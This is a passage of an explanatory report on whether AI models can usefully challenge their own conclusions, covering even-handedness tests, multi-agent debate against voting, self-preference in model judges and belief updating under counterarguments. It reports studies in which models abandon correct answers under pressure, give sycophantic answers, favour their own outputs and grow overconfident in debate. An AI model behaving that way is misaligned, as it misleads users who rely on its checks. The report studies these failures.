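Developers also give their models general rules about opposing views, mostly with politics in mind. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should, when asked, argue for most viewpoints well enough to pass the ideological Turing test. It should try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and should generally avoid unsolicited opinions and persuasion. Anthropic includes these rules in the instructions Claude receives at the start of each conversation in Anthropic's own app. The company has also used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a set of character traits. One trait, for topics that might involve biases, includes the statement "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives."

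That restraint is reasonable for a company whose product millions of voters use, but someone who asks a model to check a conclusion needs a critic that will press its objections. The rules require factual accuracy and don't forbid criticism when a user requests it. However, they leave it to the user to ask, and the user may not know that there is anything to ask about.

Anthropic tests political even-handedness by giving a model two requests from opposite sides of the same topic, such as to argue for one party's health policy and to argue for its rival's. The 2025 test used 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. It separately recorded whether each answer acknowledged the other side, for instance by including a caveat or describing the opposing view directly.

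| Model | Even-handedness | Answers that acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 31% or less |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 31% or less |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Every model left out opposing views in more than half its answers. This is less of a failing than it seems, because many of the prompts asked for a persuasive essay, an argument for one position or a funny story, which a caveat would seldom improve. The figures also don't measure how often a model would object to a conclusion it had reached itself. Acknowledging opposing views is distinct from being even-handed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most even-handed model but acknowledged opposing views no more often than Llama 4, the least even-handed.

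Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of the even-handedness grades they both gave, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent. The models' grading is therefore consistent, although models can agree because they miss the same things. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes some of the disagreements, in which Claude was stricter about pairs where both answers were helpful but one was clearer and more persuasive.

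Newer models score almost perfectly on even-handedness. In October 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 99 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could not find how many prompt pairs Anthropic had used or which model had graded them. It ran its own test on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a judge from another developer rated them even-handed on 34 to 36 of the 36 pairs. The test is too small to confirm the 99 per cent figure, but it showed no sign of a large bias.

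#### Why balance doesn't find errors

A model could get a perfect score for even-handedness by writing two equally good essays, one for and one against the four-day week, without detecting that seven of the studies use the same state's data. The test compares the essays only with each other, not with the evidence. This is appropriate where people disagree about values, such as how much a free Friday is worth to a family. But whether the studies overlap is a question of fact, and treating both answers with equal respect would mislead the reader.

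Arguing both sides equally forcefully can mislead readers even when a model has found nothing wrong. If the twenty studies really were independent and well designed, a reader given equally forceful cases for and against their conclusion would think the evidence was evenly divided.

Paired prompts could still be useful for testing a critic, but with a different scoring rule. The tester would write two versions of the school review that differ only in whether the seven studies share their data, and ask the model for its strongest objection to each. The two answers should be about equally forceful in a political test, but not in this one, because equally forceful objections would not help the reader decide which version to believe.

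## When one model plays every side

When a model challenges its own answer, it may miss a flaw for the same reason it missed it while writing. How likely this is depends on what the author and critic roles share.

### Shared weights, training data and context

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it responds to a text. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they have the same skills and tend to make the same kinds of mistake. They don't always give the same answer, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. Two copies might make different slips in arithmetic, but if the model never learned to check whether studies draw on the same data, neither copy is likely to check.

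Models from different companies have different weights but may have learned from much of the same text. If most articles about the four-day week treat the seven studies from one state as independent, several models may do so too.

A model's context is everything it can read as it writes, including its instructions, any documents and its own earlier words. A critic that continues the author's conversation reads the author's reasoning before it looks for flaws. A fresh copy that receives only the twenty studies and the conclusion has the same weights as the author but shares less of its context.

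Context is the easiest of these to change, and changing it can make a large difference. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how well models correct an error in their own output with how well they correct the same error when it seems to come from someone else. They did worse on their own output, by an average of 64.5 per cent, a shortfall the paper calls a blind spot. The weights were the same in both cases, so the models could correct many of the errors they left in their own text. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent.

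Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate or share a developer or design. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 out of a possible 1, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

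These figures measure how models answer questions, not how they criticise answers. A critic may find a flaw in an answer it would have given itself, since checking can be easier than solving. But it is unlikely to catch an error that comes from a mistaken belief it shares with the model that wrote the answer.

### How overlap weakens a critic

Suppose an author leaves 100 errors in its work. The critic can't see errors in its blind spots at all, and it catches any other error 80 per cent of the time. If a share *s* of the author's errors falls in the critic's blind spots,

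chance of catching an error = 0.8 × (1 − s)

Extra copies of the critic can catch errors that one copy missed by chance. If each copy has a 20 per cent chance of missing an error outside the blind spots they share, and three copies read the work separately, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. The chance of catching an error inside the blind spots is still zero.

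| Errors in the critic's blind spots | Caught by one critic | Caught by at least one of three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 89% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 8% | 10% |

If every copy of a model misses the same fraction s of the errors in a piece of work, adding more copies can't raise the fraction caught above 1 − s. When s is 90 per cent, the copies can catch at most 10 per cent of the errors, so a single critic finding nothing is little reason to trust the work.

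A model that checks its own answer will probably miss many of the errors in it, because the errors still there are the ones it didn't notice while writing. It can therefore be good at finding errors in general and bad at finding these. A test with planted errors may overstate how well a model checks its own work, because whoever plants the errors chooses them without regard to what the model tends to miss. A fairer test would use mistakes that the model made itself and that someone else has since found.

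### Ways for a model to argue with itself

In the simplest method, critique and revise, a model writes an answer, criticises it, and then answers again, taking the criticism into account. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a model that judges which of two answers is better. After choosing, the model checks its choice for signs of bias, such as a preference for the longer answer, and then reconsiders.

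In another method, the model argues every side before choosing an answer. In *Let's Argue Both Sides*, Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024) have a model write one argument for and one against each possible answer. The model then ranks the pairs of arguments and gives the answer with the strongest case. In a variant, it writes down what would have to be true for each answer to be right and ranks the answers by how plausible those assumptions are.

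Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy tested nine models on nine tasks and report that the method beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning in 47 of the 81 combinations. That count includes wins by either variant of the method, and the better variant alone won in 42, just over half. Small models gained the most. They suggest that a capable model that would otherwise answer correctly may switch to a wrong answer after building a good case for it.

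Counterfactual self-questioning targets individual steps. In the version by Parab (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models*, a model solves a mathematics problem and then asks itself questions of the form "What if this step is wrong?" For each of one to three such questions it writes an alternative solution. Every solution in the group then receives a reward:

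reward = α × correct + β × repairs an error − γ × incoherent

The constants α, β and γ set how much each part counts. Training makes a solution more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 point, nothing else counts, and the original solution is wrong while two alternatives are right. The average reward is 0.67, so the original is 0.67 below average and each alternative is 0.33 above.

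The same weights produce the solution, the questions and the alternatives, but the reward for correctness comes from an answer key, so the model gets outside help that it wouldn't have if it only challenged itself. The detailed results show gains of only 0.2 to 2.7 points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning, although Parab's abstract reports 6.7 to 12.4. Parab describes the comparison model in one place as trained without the self-questioning and in another as not trained this way at all. If the second description is right, some of the gain may come from practice with the answer key.

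Multi-agent debate gives each copy of the model its own context. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the copies first answer independently, then read one another's answers and revise their own for a fixed number of rounds before the vote. No copy has to defend a side, and none is rewarded for finding another's mistake.

### Why the comparison must hold cost equal

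Three copies of a model that debate for three rounds write nine answers. Comparing the result with a single answer would give debate credit for the eight extra attempts. A fairer comparison is with a vote among nine answers that the model writes separately.

Voting alone can improve accuracy a good deal. If a question has two possible answers and each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority vote over nine attempts is right 73 per cent of the time. But if each attempt has a 40 per cent chance, the vote is right only 27 per cent of the time. Voting makes the answer the model already favours more likely to win, so it corrects occasional slips but makes errors more frequent when the model has a misconception.

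Counting answers understates how much text a debate processes, because debaters also read one another's answers. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, matched three-round debates with separate answers and votes. Both methods produced about the same amount of text, but the debates processed 3.4 times as much in total because the copies kept rereading one another. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) treats this as a trade-off, in which reading text from other copies uses up a budget that a model could have used for its own reasoning.

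Giving methods the same limit doesn't guarantee that they use the same number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, either. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) allowed each method 960 tokens. On questions that required combining several facts, a typical vote used between 26 and 117 tokens, depending on the model, while a typical debate used between 422 and 518. Debate didn't clearly win, but if it had, the extra writing might have been the reason.

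Mistakes in setting up an experiment can also make debate look worse than it is. Ferreira and colleagues found that some of their debates were longer than the models could take in, and that the software had shortened them without warning. Fixing this moved debate from 1.8 points behind voting to level with it.

### Copies that talk and copies that work alone

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested whether copies of a model gain anything from reading one another's responses. They ran teams of ten copies through three rounds on hard arithmetic and academic questions. In one condition, the copies debated. In the self-correction condition, each copy saw only its own previous answer and an instruction to revise it. In the third, each copy received other copies' reasoning about unrelated problems. All three conditions ended with a vote among the ten copies.

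| Model | Questions | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arithmetic | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Arithmetic | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Academic | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Academic | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
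| Llama-3.1-8B | Academic | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Self-correction scored higher than debate in every row, although the differences for Llama may be due to chance. It also used fewer tokens. On the academic questions, Qwen processed about 6,200 tokens per question for self-correction and 17,400 for debate.

If the copies improved by checking each other's work, relevant reasoning should have helped them more than the unrelated reasoning did, but it helped less in five of the six rows. Debate mostly made the copies agree. On the academic questions, an average of 90 per cent of the Qwen copies ended on the same answer after debate, compared with 82 per cent after self-correction, yet the debaters were less accurate. With Ministral, at least one of the ten debaters had the right answer to 81 per cent of those questions, but the right answer won the vote on only 62 per cent.

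The result shows that reading the other copies' reasoning added nothing to revising and voting. These were small models, though, and each copy saw at most 140 tokens of another's reasoning, so it had little to check. The self-correction teams also had ten members and a vote, so the result doesn't show that one model revising one answer would do as well.

Choi and colleagues found that voting alone explains most of the benefit attributed to multi-agent debate. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over seven tests was 72.1 per cent for a single answer, 73.8 per cent for the best form of debate and 76.9 per cent for a vote with no discussion. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4 per cent. Voting also took less computation because each copy wrote only one answer. Debate scored higher than voting on some individual tests, including medical questions with Qwen.

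#### Why discussion may cancel out

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Imagine that a copy's belief is a bag of ten balls, six marked with the right answer and four with a wrong one. It answers by drawing a ball, so it is right 60 per cent of the time. After hearing another copy's answer, it adds a matching ball to the bag. If the other copy has the same belief, the average share of right balls afterwards is

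0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

The exchange may move a particular copy towards or away from the truth, but the average change is zero. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

The copies in this model count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If good reasons persuade more than bad ones, right answers will spread and debate can beat a vote, but the theorem does not cover that case. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves a version of this in which copies state their confidence, and the group's beliefs improve if copies are more confident when they are right. The experiments suggest that good reasons usually have only a weak advantage among copies of small models.

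Larger comparisons support this. Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 open models and found average accuracies of 80.4 per cent for a single answer, 84.4 per cent for debate and 84.8 per cent for a vote over the same number of answers. In a separate test with teams of different models, nearly all the improvement came from the first exchange.

#### Errors that every copy makes

Average accuracy can hide the corrections debate makes, because debate also introduces errors. Hu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 300 questions that required combining several facts. Compared with a majority vote among three separate attempts, debate corrected 47 wrong answers and replaced 37 correct answers with wrong ones. All three attempts agreed on 127 of the questions, so a vote could not have helped there. Debate corrected 17 of these and got 18 wrong that had been right. According to the paper's abstract, 66 per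 cent of the useful corrections came when the votes were unanimous but wrong. The counts in the paper's table show that this figure includes two-to-one splits, and that unanimous errors account for 36 per cent.

Discussion can therefore fix a mistake that every copy makes at first, so the model can sometimes detect such a mistake. But a user who sees the copies change their answers can't tell whether they have corrected an error or made one.

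Models that debate each other often don't change their positions at all. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three recent models discuss 50 questions of political and social opinion, with instructions to reply in a friendly, neutral or hostile tone. The models reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 per cent of replies under friendly instructions, depending on the group, and in 10 to 19 per cent under hostile ones. Yet their final choices matched their initial ones in 92 to 97 per cent of comparisons.

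The questions had no right answers, so keeping an opinion wasn't a mistake. But the result is a reason not to judge a self-challenge by how critical it sounds, since a model can argue against its own answer when prompted and still keep it.

### Different models, and training on debate

People who defend multi-agent debate argue that these experiments leave out what makes discussion useful. Pecher's thesis, *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), starts from Mercier and Sperber's theory that reasoning works best among people who disagree. Pecher argues that similar models told to cooperate don't challenge bad arguments enough, and reports that debate among a suitably varied set of models improves their accuracy on questionnaires, even when some of them do poorly alone.

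Ferreira and colleagues provide some support for this. When most members were wrong at first, groups of different models overturned the majority 63.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.9 per cent for groups made up of copies of one model. The mixed groups may have done better because they included a stronger model, rather than because their members were more independent.

Across 80 groups of three different models, debate was 88.4 per cent accurate, while a vote over nine separate answers from the same three models was 89.4 per cent accurate. Variety makes discussion more effective at repairing errors, but this doesn't establish that discussion is the best use of varied models. Voting can also be less accurate than the best model alone. On the questions about Colombian law, a vote among fifteen models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best model was right 90.5 per cent of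 the time. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting doesn't reliably pick out the correct answer.

The strongest evidence for debate among copies comes from training. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, had three copies of a model debate a problem for two rounds. They then trained the model, without an answer key, to prefer reasoning that led to the majority's answer over reasoning that led to any other. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama-8B's accuracy rose from 32.8 to 59.7 per cent in debate and from 22.9 to 46.0 per cent when it worked alone.

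Gains this large show that copies of a model can produce a useful training signal for one another, at least in models of two to eight billion parameters. This probably worked because the majority was right more often than a typical single attempt. But the training rewarded agreement rather than correctness, so on a question where most copies make the same mistake, it would teach the model to make that mistake more consistently.

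*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes another limit. As the rounds go on, the copies read increasingly similar text and their answers become more alike, so the final vote combines fewer independent answers. Training can still give debate an advantage over voting by making the copies better at using criticism. Copies with the same weights can also oppose each other usefully, as Google DeepMind's debate training showed, but there the two roles had opposed rewards.

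### Does a model favour its own answers?

A model criticizing its own work could see a flaw and excuse it because the work is its own. Many experiments have found that models acting as judges choose their own answers more often than they should. This is hard to interpret, because a model tends to give wrong answers to questions it finds difficult, and it will also find answers to those questions difficult to judge.

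In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations by replacing a judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. Suppose the judge prefers its own wrong answer to a second model's right one 40 per cent of the time. If it prefers a third model's wrong answer to that same right one 35 per cent of the time, only five of those 40 percentage points come from the answer being its own.

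In repeats of four earlier studies with this control, only about half of the findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. On questions about stories, Llama-3.1-8B had seemed to favour its own wrong answers, but it turned out to favour other models' wrong answers slightly more.

Some of the bias is real, however, and it doesn't disappear in more capable models. On general requests, Roytburg and colleagues found no excess preference in the three smallest Qwen2.5 models. It then rose with size, to 5 points at 7 billion parameters, 9 at 14 billion and 12 at 32 billion.

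Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They collected pairs of answers of nearly equal quality and measured whether a model chose its own more often than its general preferences would predict. Among 20 models, the more capable ones were often no less biased. Having a judge compare answers on separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5 per cent on average. Two other models decided which answers were equally good, and people who checked difficult cases agreed with them 79.8 per cent of the time, so some of the pairs probably weren't equal.

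Telling a model that the work is its own seems to matter much less. Yin and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a choice it had made between two answers and asked it to check that choice for bias. They told it either that the choice was its own or that a different model had made it, and changed nothing else. Across seven kinds of bias, accuracy after the review differed by at most 0.8 percentage points.

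This doesn't necessarily conflict with the large effect in *Self-Correction Bench*, because the two experiments changed different things. In *Self-Correction Bench*, the error was either in the model's own output or came from outside. Yin and colleagues presented the earlier choice for review in both conditions and showed the critic only which answer had won, not the reasoning behind it. Together, the results suggest that a self-critic should review an answer as a separate document, and that pretending somebody else wrote it adds little.

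#### What the self-critic still missed

The label made no difference, but both versions of the critic had the same weights, so the experiment doesn't rule out that an independent critic would do better. Another test by Yin and colleagues shows that a critic can have the right facts and still fail. Some wrong answers included invented citations to make them seem authoritative, and Claude Opus 4.6 initially chose the wrong answer in 106 of 500 cases. Having the model review its own choice corrected 28 of those errors, while warning it about false authority before it chose corrected 62.

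In a typical failure, the critic identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still called the choice unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. The critic was applying the wrong standard rather than favouring its own work, and would probably have judged anyone else's work the same way.

An independent critic can be less helpful than self-review. Yin and colleagues also tried a separate, smaller model that other researchers had trained to detect bias. On three kinds of bias absent from its training, its advice made the judges less accurate in five of nine cases, while self-review helped in all nine. Users may have to choose between a more skilled critic and a more independent one.

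### Conversations inside one model's reasoning

Many current models write out private reasoning before they answer, and they often question and contradict themselves in it. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that this self-questioning works like a conversation among several perspectives, and that the conversation helps the model reason.

Researchers compared the reasoning of two models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with that of ordinary models on 8,262 problems. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, and conflicts between views. These were far more common in the reasoning models' output, even after the researchers accounted for its length. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly objected to its own steps, while the ordinary model went straight to a wrong answer.

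Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in many ways, so the researchers also altered one model's internal activity directly. In a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of activity that accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!" They then tested the model on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent. The model also checked its results and abandoned failed approaches more often when the pattern was stronger.

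They also trained small models on solutions to the same problems, written as either dialogues or monologues, and then rewarded the models for right answers. After 40 steps of the reward stage, a Qwen model that had started with dialogues was right about 38 per cent of the time, compared with about 28 per cent for one that had started with monologues. With a Llama model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. A Qwen model that received neither kind of example still began to produce self-questioning text, from the reward for right answers alone, and eventually caught up.

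This is good evidence that arguing with itself can help a model, at least on problems where it can recognise a right answer. In the number game, the model can follow up any doubt by checking a sum. The surprise pattern may work much as the word "Wait" does in *Self-Correction Bench*, by prompting the model to use an ability it already has.

Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the perspectives are independent. Gemini counted the perspectives in each piece of reasoning and marked which text belonged to each. It did this fairly well on transcripts of human debates, attributing 82 per cent of the text correctly when there were two speakers. But people in a debate have separate memories and educations, while the perspectives in a model's reasoning come from the same weights and training data, and the model generates each one with all the earlier text in its context. The perspectives can differ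 in tone and apparent expertise and still be wrong about the same things.

To measure how independent a second voice is, researchers would have to collect errors the model left uncorrected and count how many the second voice catches. They would then compare that count with how many a fresh copy, a different model and a person each catch at the same cost. In the school review, a second voice that asks where the studies got their data could well expose the overlap, because the answer is in the papers. It couldn't expose a change to the state's tests that neither the papers nor the training data mention.

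## How much a counterargument should change the answer

When a model challenges its own conclusion and finds an objection to the school review, it has to decide how much less confident to be. That should depend on how much more often such an objection turns up when the conclusion is wrong than when it is right. How strong the objection sounds is a poor guide.

### Why a convincing objection can be weak evidence

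A capable model can write a plausible case against almost any conclusion, including a true one. Let p be the model's confidence before it sees an objection. Let r be the chance of such an objection appearing if the conclusion is right, and w the chance if it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the new confidence:

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × w)

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the model is 80 per cent confident that the four-day week doesn't lower test scores. When asked for an objection, it produces a good-sounding one 90 per cent of the time if its conclusion is wrong and 80 per cent of the time if it is right. Its confidence should then fall only slightly:

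0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.64 / 0.82 ≈ 78 per cent

Now suppose the model checks its objection against the twenty studies. An objection survives the check 60 per cent of the time if the conclusion is wrong and 10 per cent of the time if it is right. If one survives, confidence should halve:

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 40 per cent

In the school example, the counterargument survives if the seven papers use one state's data and that state's schools were already improving before they switched. The chance is 10 per cent rather than zero because some true conclusions also rest on flawed evidence.

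If a model is 80 per cent confident in an answer, it might expect a 20 per cent chance that checking will turn up an objection that survives, which would lower its confidence to 40 per cent. If no objection survives, its confidence should rise to 90 per cent. Weighted by their chances, these two outcomes average out at the original 80 per cent. A model that becomes less confident every time it challenges itself, whatever it finds, is therefore making a mistake, because if it could predict the fall, it should have been less confident to begin with.

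Asking for the strongest objection can make a good-sounding one even less informative. Suppose a single attempt produces a convincing objection 40 per cent of the time against a wrong conclusion and 20 per cent of the time against a right one. A convincing objection should then lower confidence in the conclusion from 80 to 67 per cent. But if the model makes ten independent attempts and presents the best, it will find a convincing objection 99 per cent of the time against a wrong conclusion and 89 per cent of the time against a right one, so confidence should fall only to 78 per cent. The reader sees the same objection either way, and so needs to know how many attempts the model made.

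### Right answers that change under argument

Models often treat a plausible argument as much stronger evidence than it is. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) told models to argue for the wrong options on 2,052 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each argument was to be one, three, five or ten sentences long. In a new session, a model answered each question normally. If it was right, it read one of its own arguments for a wrong option, introduced by a remark that the reasoning supported another choice, and answered again.

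| Model | Right answers changed | Right answers changed when told the argument was its own |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

Longer arguments were hardly more effective. On average, models changed 48.4 per cent of their right answers after a one-sentence argument and 50.2 per cent after a ten-sentence one, and only the two smaller Qwen models clearly changed more of theirs after longer arguments. Much of the effect may therefore come from being challenged at all, and less from the reasoning. Nikeghbal and colleagues didn't include a meaningless argument for comparison, so they can't separate the two.

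Models changed 20.9 per cent of their right answers in elementary mathematics but 80.8 per cent on questions about moral disputes. A model can check an argument about arithmetic by redoing the sum, but it has no such test for a moral question, and often none for a judgement about how much weight a study deserves.

Telling a model that it had written the argument itself raised the rate by 7.1 percentage points on average. Part of this increase may be reasonable. The model read that it had produced this reasoning in an earlier session when asked the same question. If that were true, two of its own attempts would disagree, which would be a good reason for doubt. In fact, the experimenters had instructed the model to argue for that option.

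The experiment also supports the assumption that models can argue against the truth almost as easily as for it. GPT-5.1 refused only 0.1 per cent of the instructions to defend a wrong option. Across all seven models, the refusal rate was 13.5 per cent on questions the model answered correctly and 11.6 per cent on questions it got wrong, so a model's willingness to make a case is very weak evidence of whether it knows the right answer. The three models that changed their own answers least also most often changed other models' answers with their arguments for wrong options. When Nikeghbal and colleagues picked the most effective argument for each question from all the models, the average share of answers that changed rose from 50.2 to 61.5 per cent.

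Two limits of the study by Nikeghbal and colleagues matter for self-challenge. They turned off the models' private reasoning, and they tested only answers that were initially correct. A model that never changed its answers would have got a perfect score, even if it also kept its wrong answers after every good objection.

### Tests with reasoning on

Reasoning helps models resist bad arguments, though only a little in the one direct comparison. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, tested three models with reasoning switched on and off. After answering a question correctly, each model read another model's argument for a wrong answer. Switching reasoning on reduced how often the models adopted the wrong answer by an average of 3.4 percentage points when they saw only the other model's message, and by 10.4 points when they also saw its private reasoning.

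The same experiments give a reason to distrust arguments that only look thorough. A persuader's message succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time on its own and 65.8 per cent of the time with the persuader's reasoning added. But meaningless padding of the same length raised the success rate to 62.3 per cent, and repeatedly stating the conclusion raised it to 70.9 per cent. Content still mattered somewhat, because adding a different model's reasoning about the same question lowered the rate to 32.4 per cent.

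Newer reasoning models vary widely in how often they abandon a correct answer when challenged. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged nine of these models for eight rounds after a correct answer. Eight were steadier than GPT-4o, an older model without this kind of reasoning. GPT-5.1 gave a wrong answer at some point on 33 of the 578 questions it had first got right, while Claude 4.5 did so on 347 of 664. Many of these changes were temporary. In the most common pattern, a model stayed wrong for two or more rounds and then recovered.

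The two tests used different challenges, which makes it hard to compare GPT-5.1's 6 per cent with the much worse 23 per cent in *Who Flips?*. Li and colleagues mostly applied pressure, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagreed, and gave the models almost no reasons to weigh. Suggesting a particular wrong answer worked most consistently.

Reasoning also fails to fix some errors that would matter in a research review. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B with reasoning on and off. The models gave almost no weight to sources with a specious method, but with or without reasoning, sources with specious numbers swayed them about as much as plausible ones did. A model could therefore check an objection against the school studies, find a figure that seems to support it, and not notice that the figure is meaningless.

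How often a model gives sycophantic answers, ones that shift towards the user's view, can depend as much on the kind of question as on the model. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that reason about images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave sycophantic answers at rates from 0.9 per cent on one set of questions to 76.4 per cent on another, and Gemini 3 Flash at rates from 0.9 to 25.7 per cent.

### Confidence that rises during a debate

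Models in a debate can make the opposite mistake. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates among ten models on policy questions. Each model privately estimated its chance of winning after each of three speeches. The average estimate rose from 72.9 per cent after the opening speeches, before either side had seen the other's case, to 83.3 per cent at the end. In 61.7 per cent of the debates, both models gave final estimates of 75 per cent or more.

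Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning should add up to 100 per cent, and the average should stay at 50. A model might have good reason to expect to beat a weaker opponent, but not an identical copy of itself. Yet when models debated copies of themselves, their confidence rose from 64.1 to 75.2 per cent. Even when the prompt told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent, their average estimate rose from 50.0 to 57.1 per cent over the debate.

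Prasad and Nguyen had more success with a prompt that told each model to think about why it would win and why its opponent could. Average confidence then rose by only about three points, from 67.0 to 70.1 per cent, but the models were still about 20 points too confident. American college debaters made a similar mistake in an earlier study, putting their chances of winning at 65 per cent on average.

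These figures are about winning, and a debater may expect to win with a position it would call false if asked. They also can't show which debaters were right to be confident, because the model judges often disagreed about who had won and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

### Does the model's role explain the difference?

Models changed their answers in response to counterarguments in *Who Flips?* but became more confident in Prasad and Nguyen's debates. Their roles may explain the difference, since the debaters had a side to defend, while the models in *Who Flips?* were answering questions.

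Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested a narrower version of this idea using pairs of conflicting answers from different models, each with its reasoning. In one condition, a model gave its answer, and a user then presented the other model's reasoning as a rebuttal. In the other, the same model judged both answers side by side and chose the better one.

The eight models adopted the opposing answer 56.1 per cent of the time in conversation and 43.6 per cent of the time as judges. When their original answer was correct, they abandoned it in 45.2 per cent of conversations and an average of 31.1 per cent of the time as judges. Every model except GPT-4o mini switched answers more often in conversation with a user than as a judge. The arguments were the same in both conditions, so the difference is good evidence that a model's role affects how much weight it gives an objection.

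The wording of the rebuttal had an even larger effect. Without being given a reason for C, models adopted it 84.5 per cent of the time when the user wrote "The answer should be C", compared with 24.1 per cent when a formal prompt asked them to assess C alongside their earlier analysis.

Whose answer is being challenged also matters. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, choose between two possible latitudes for a city. The model then received advice, supposedly from another model of known accuracy, and chose again. It could see its first answer in some trials but not in others.

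Gemma changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5 per cent of the time when it was hidden. The difference disappeared when the prompt said that the visible answer came from a different model. So Gemma kept its first answer more often because the prompt presented that answer as Gemma's own, not simply because Gemma could copy it.

Yet the same model overreacted to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues compared its changes in confidence with what Bayes' rule would give. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. If the two make their mistakes independently, the model's confidence should fall to 63 per cent. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have, which would mean a fall to 37 per cent in this example. When the advice supported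 its answer, its confidence changed by roughly the right amount. A model can therefore give too much weight to its own answer or to criticism of it, depending on what it is shown.

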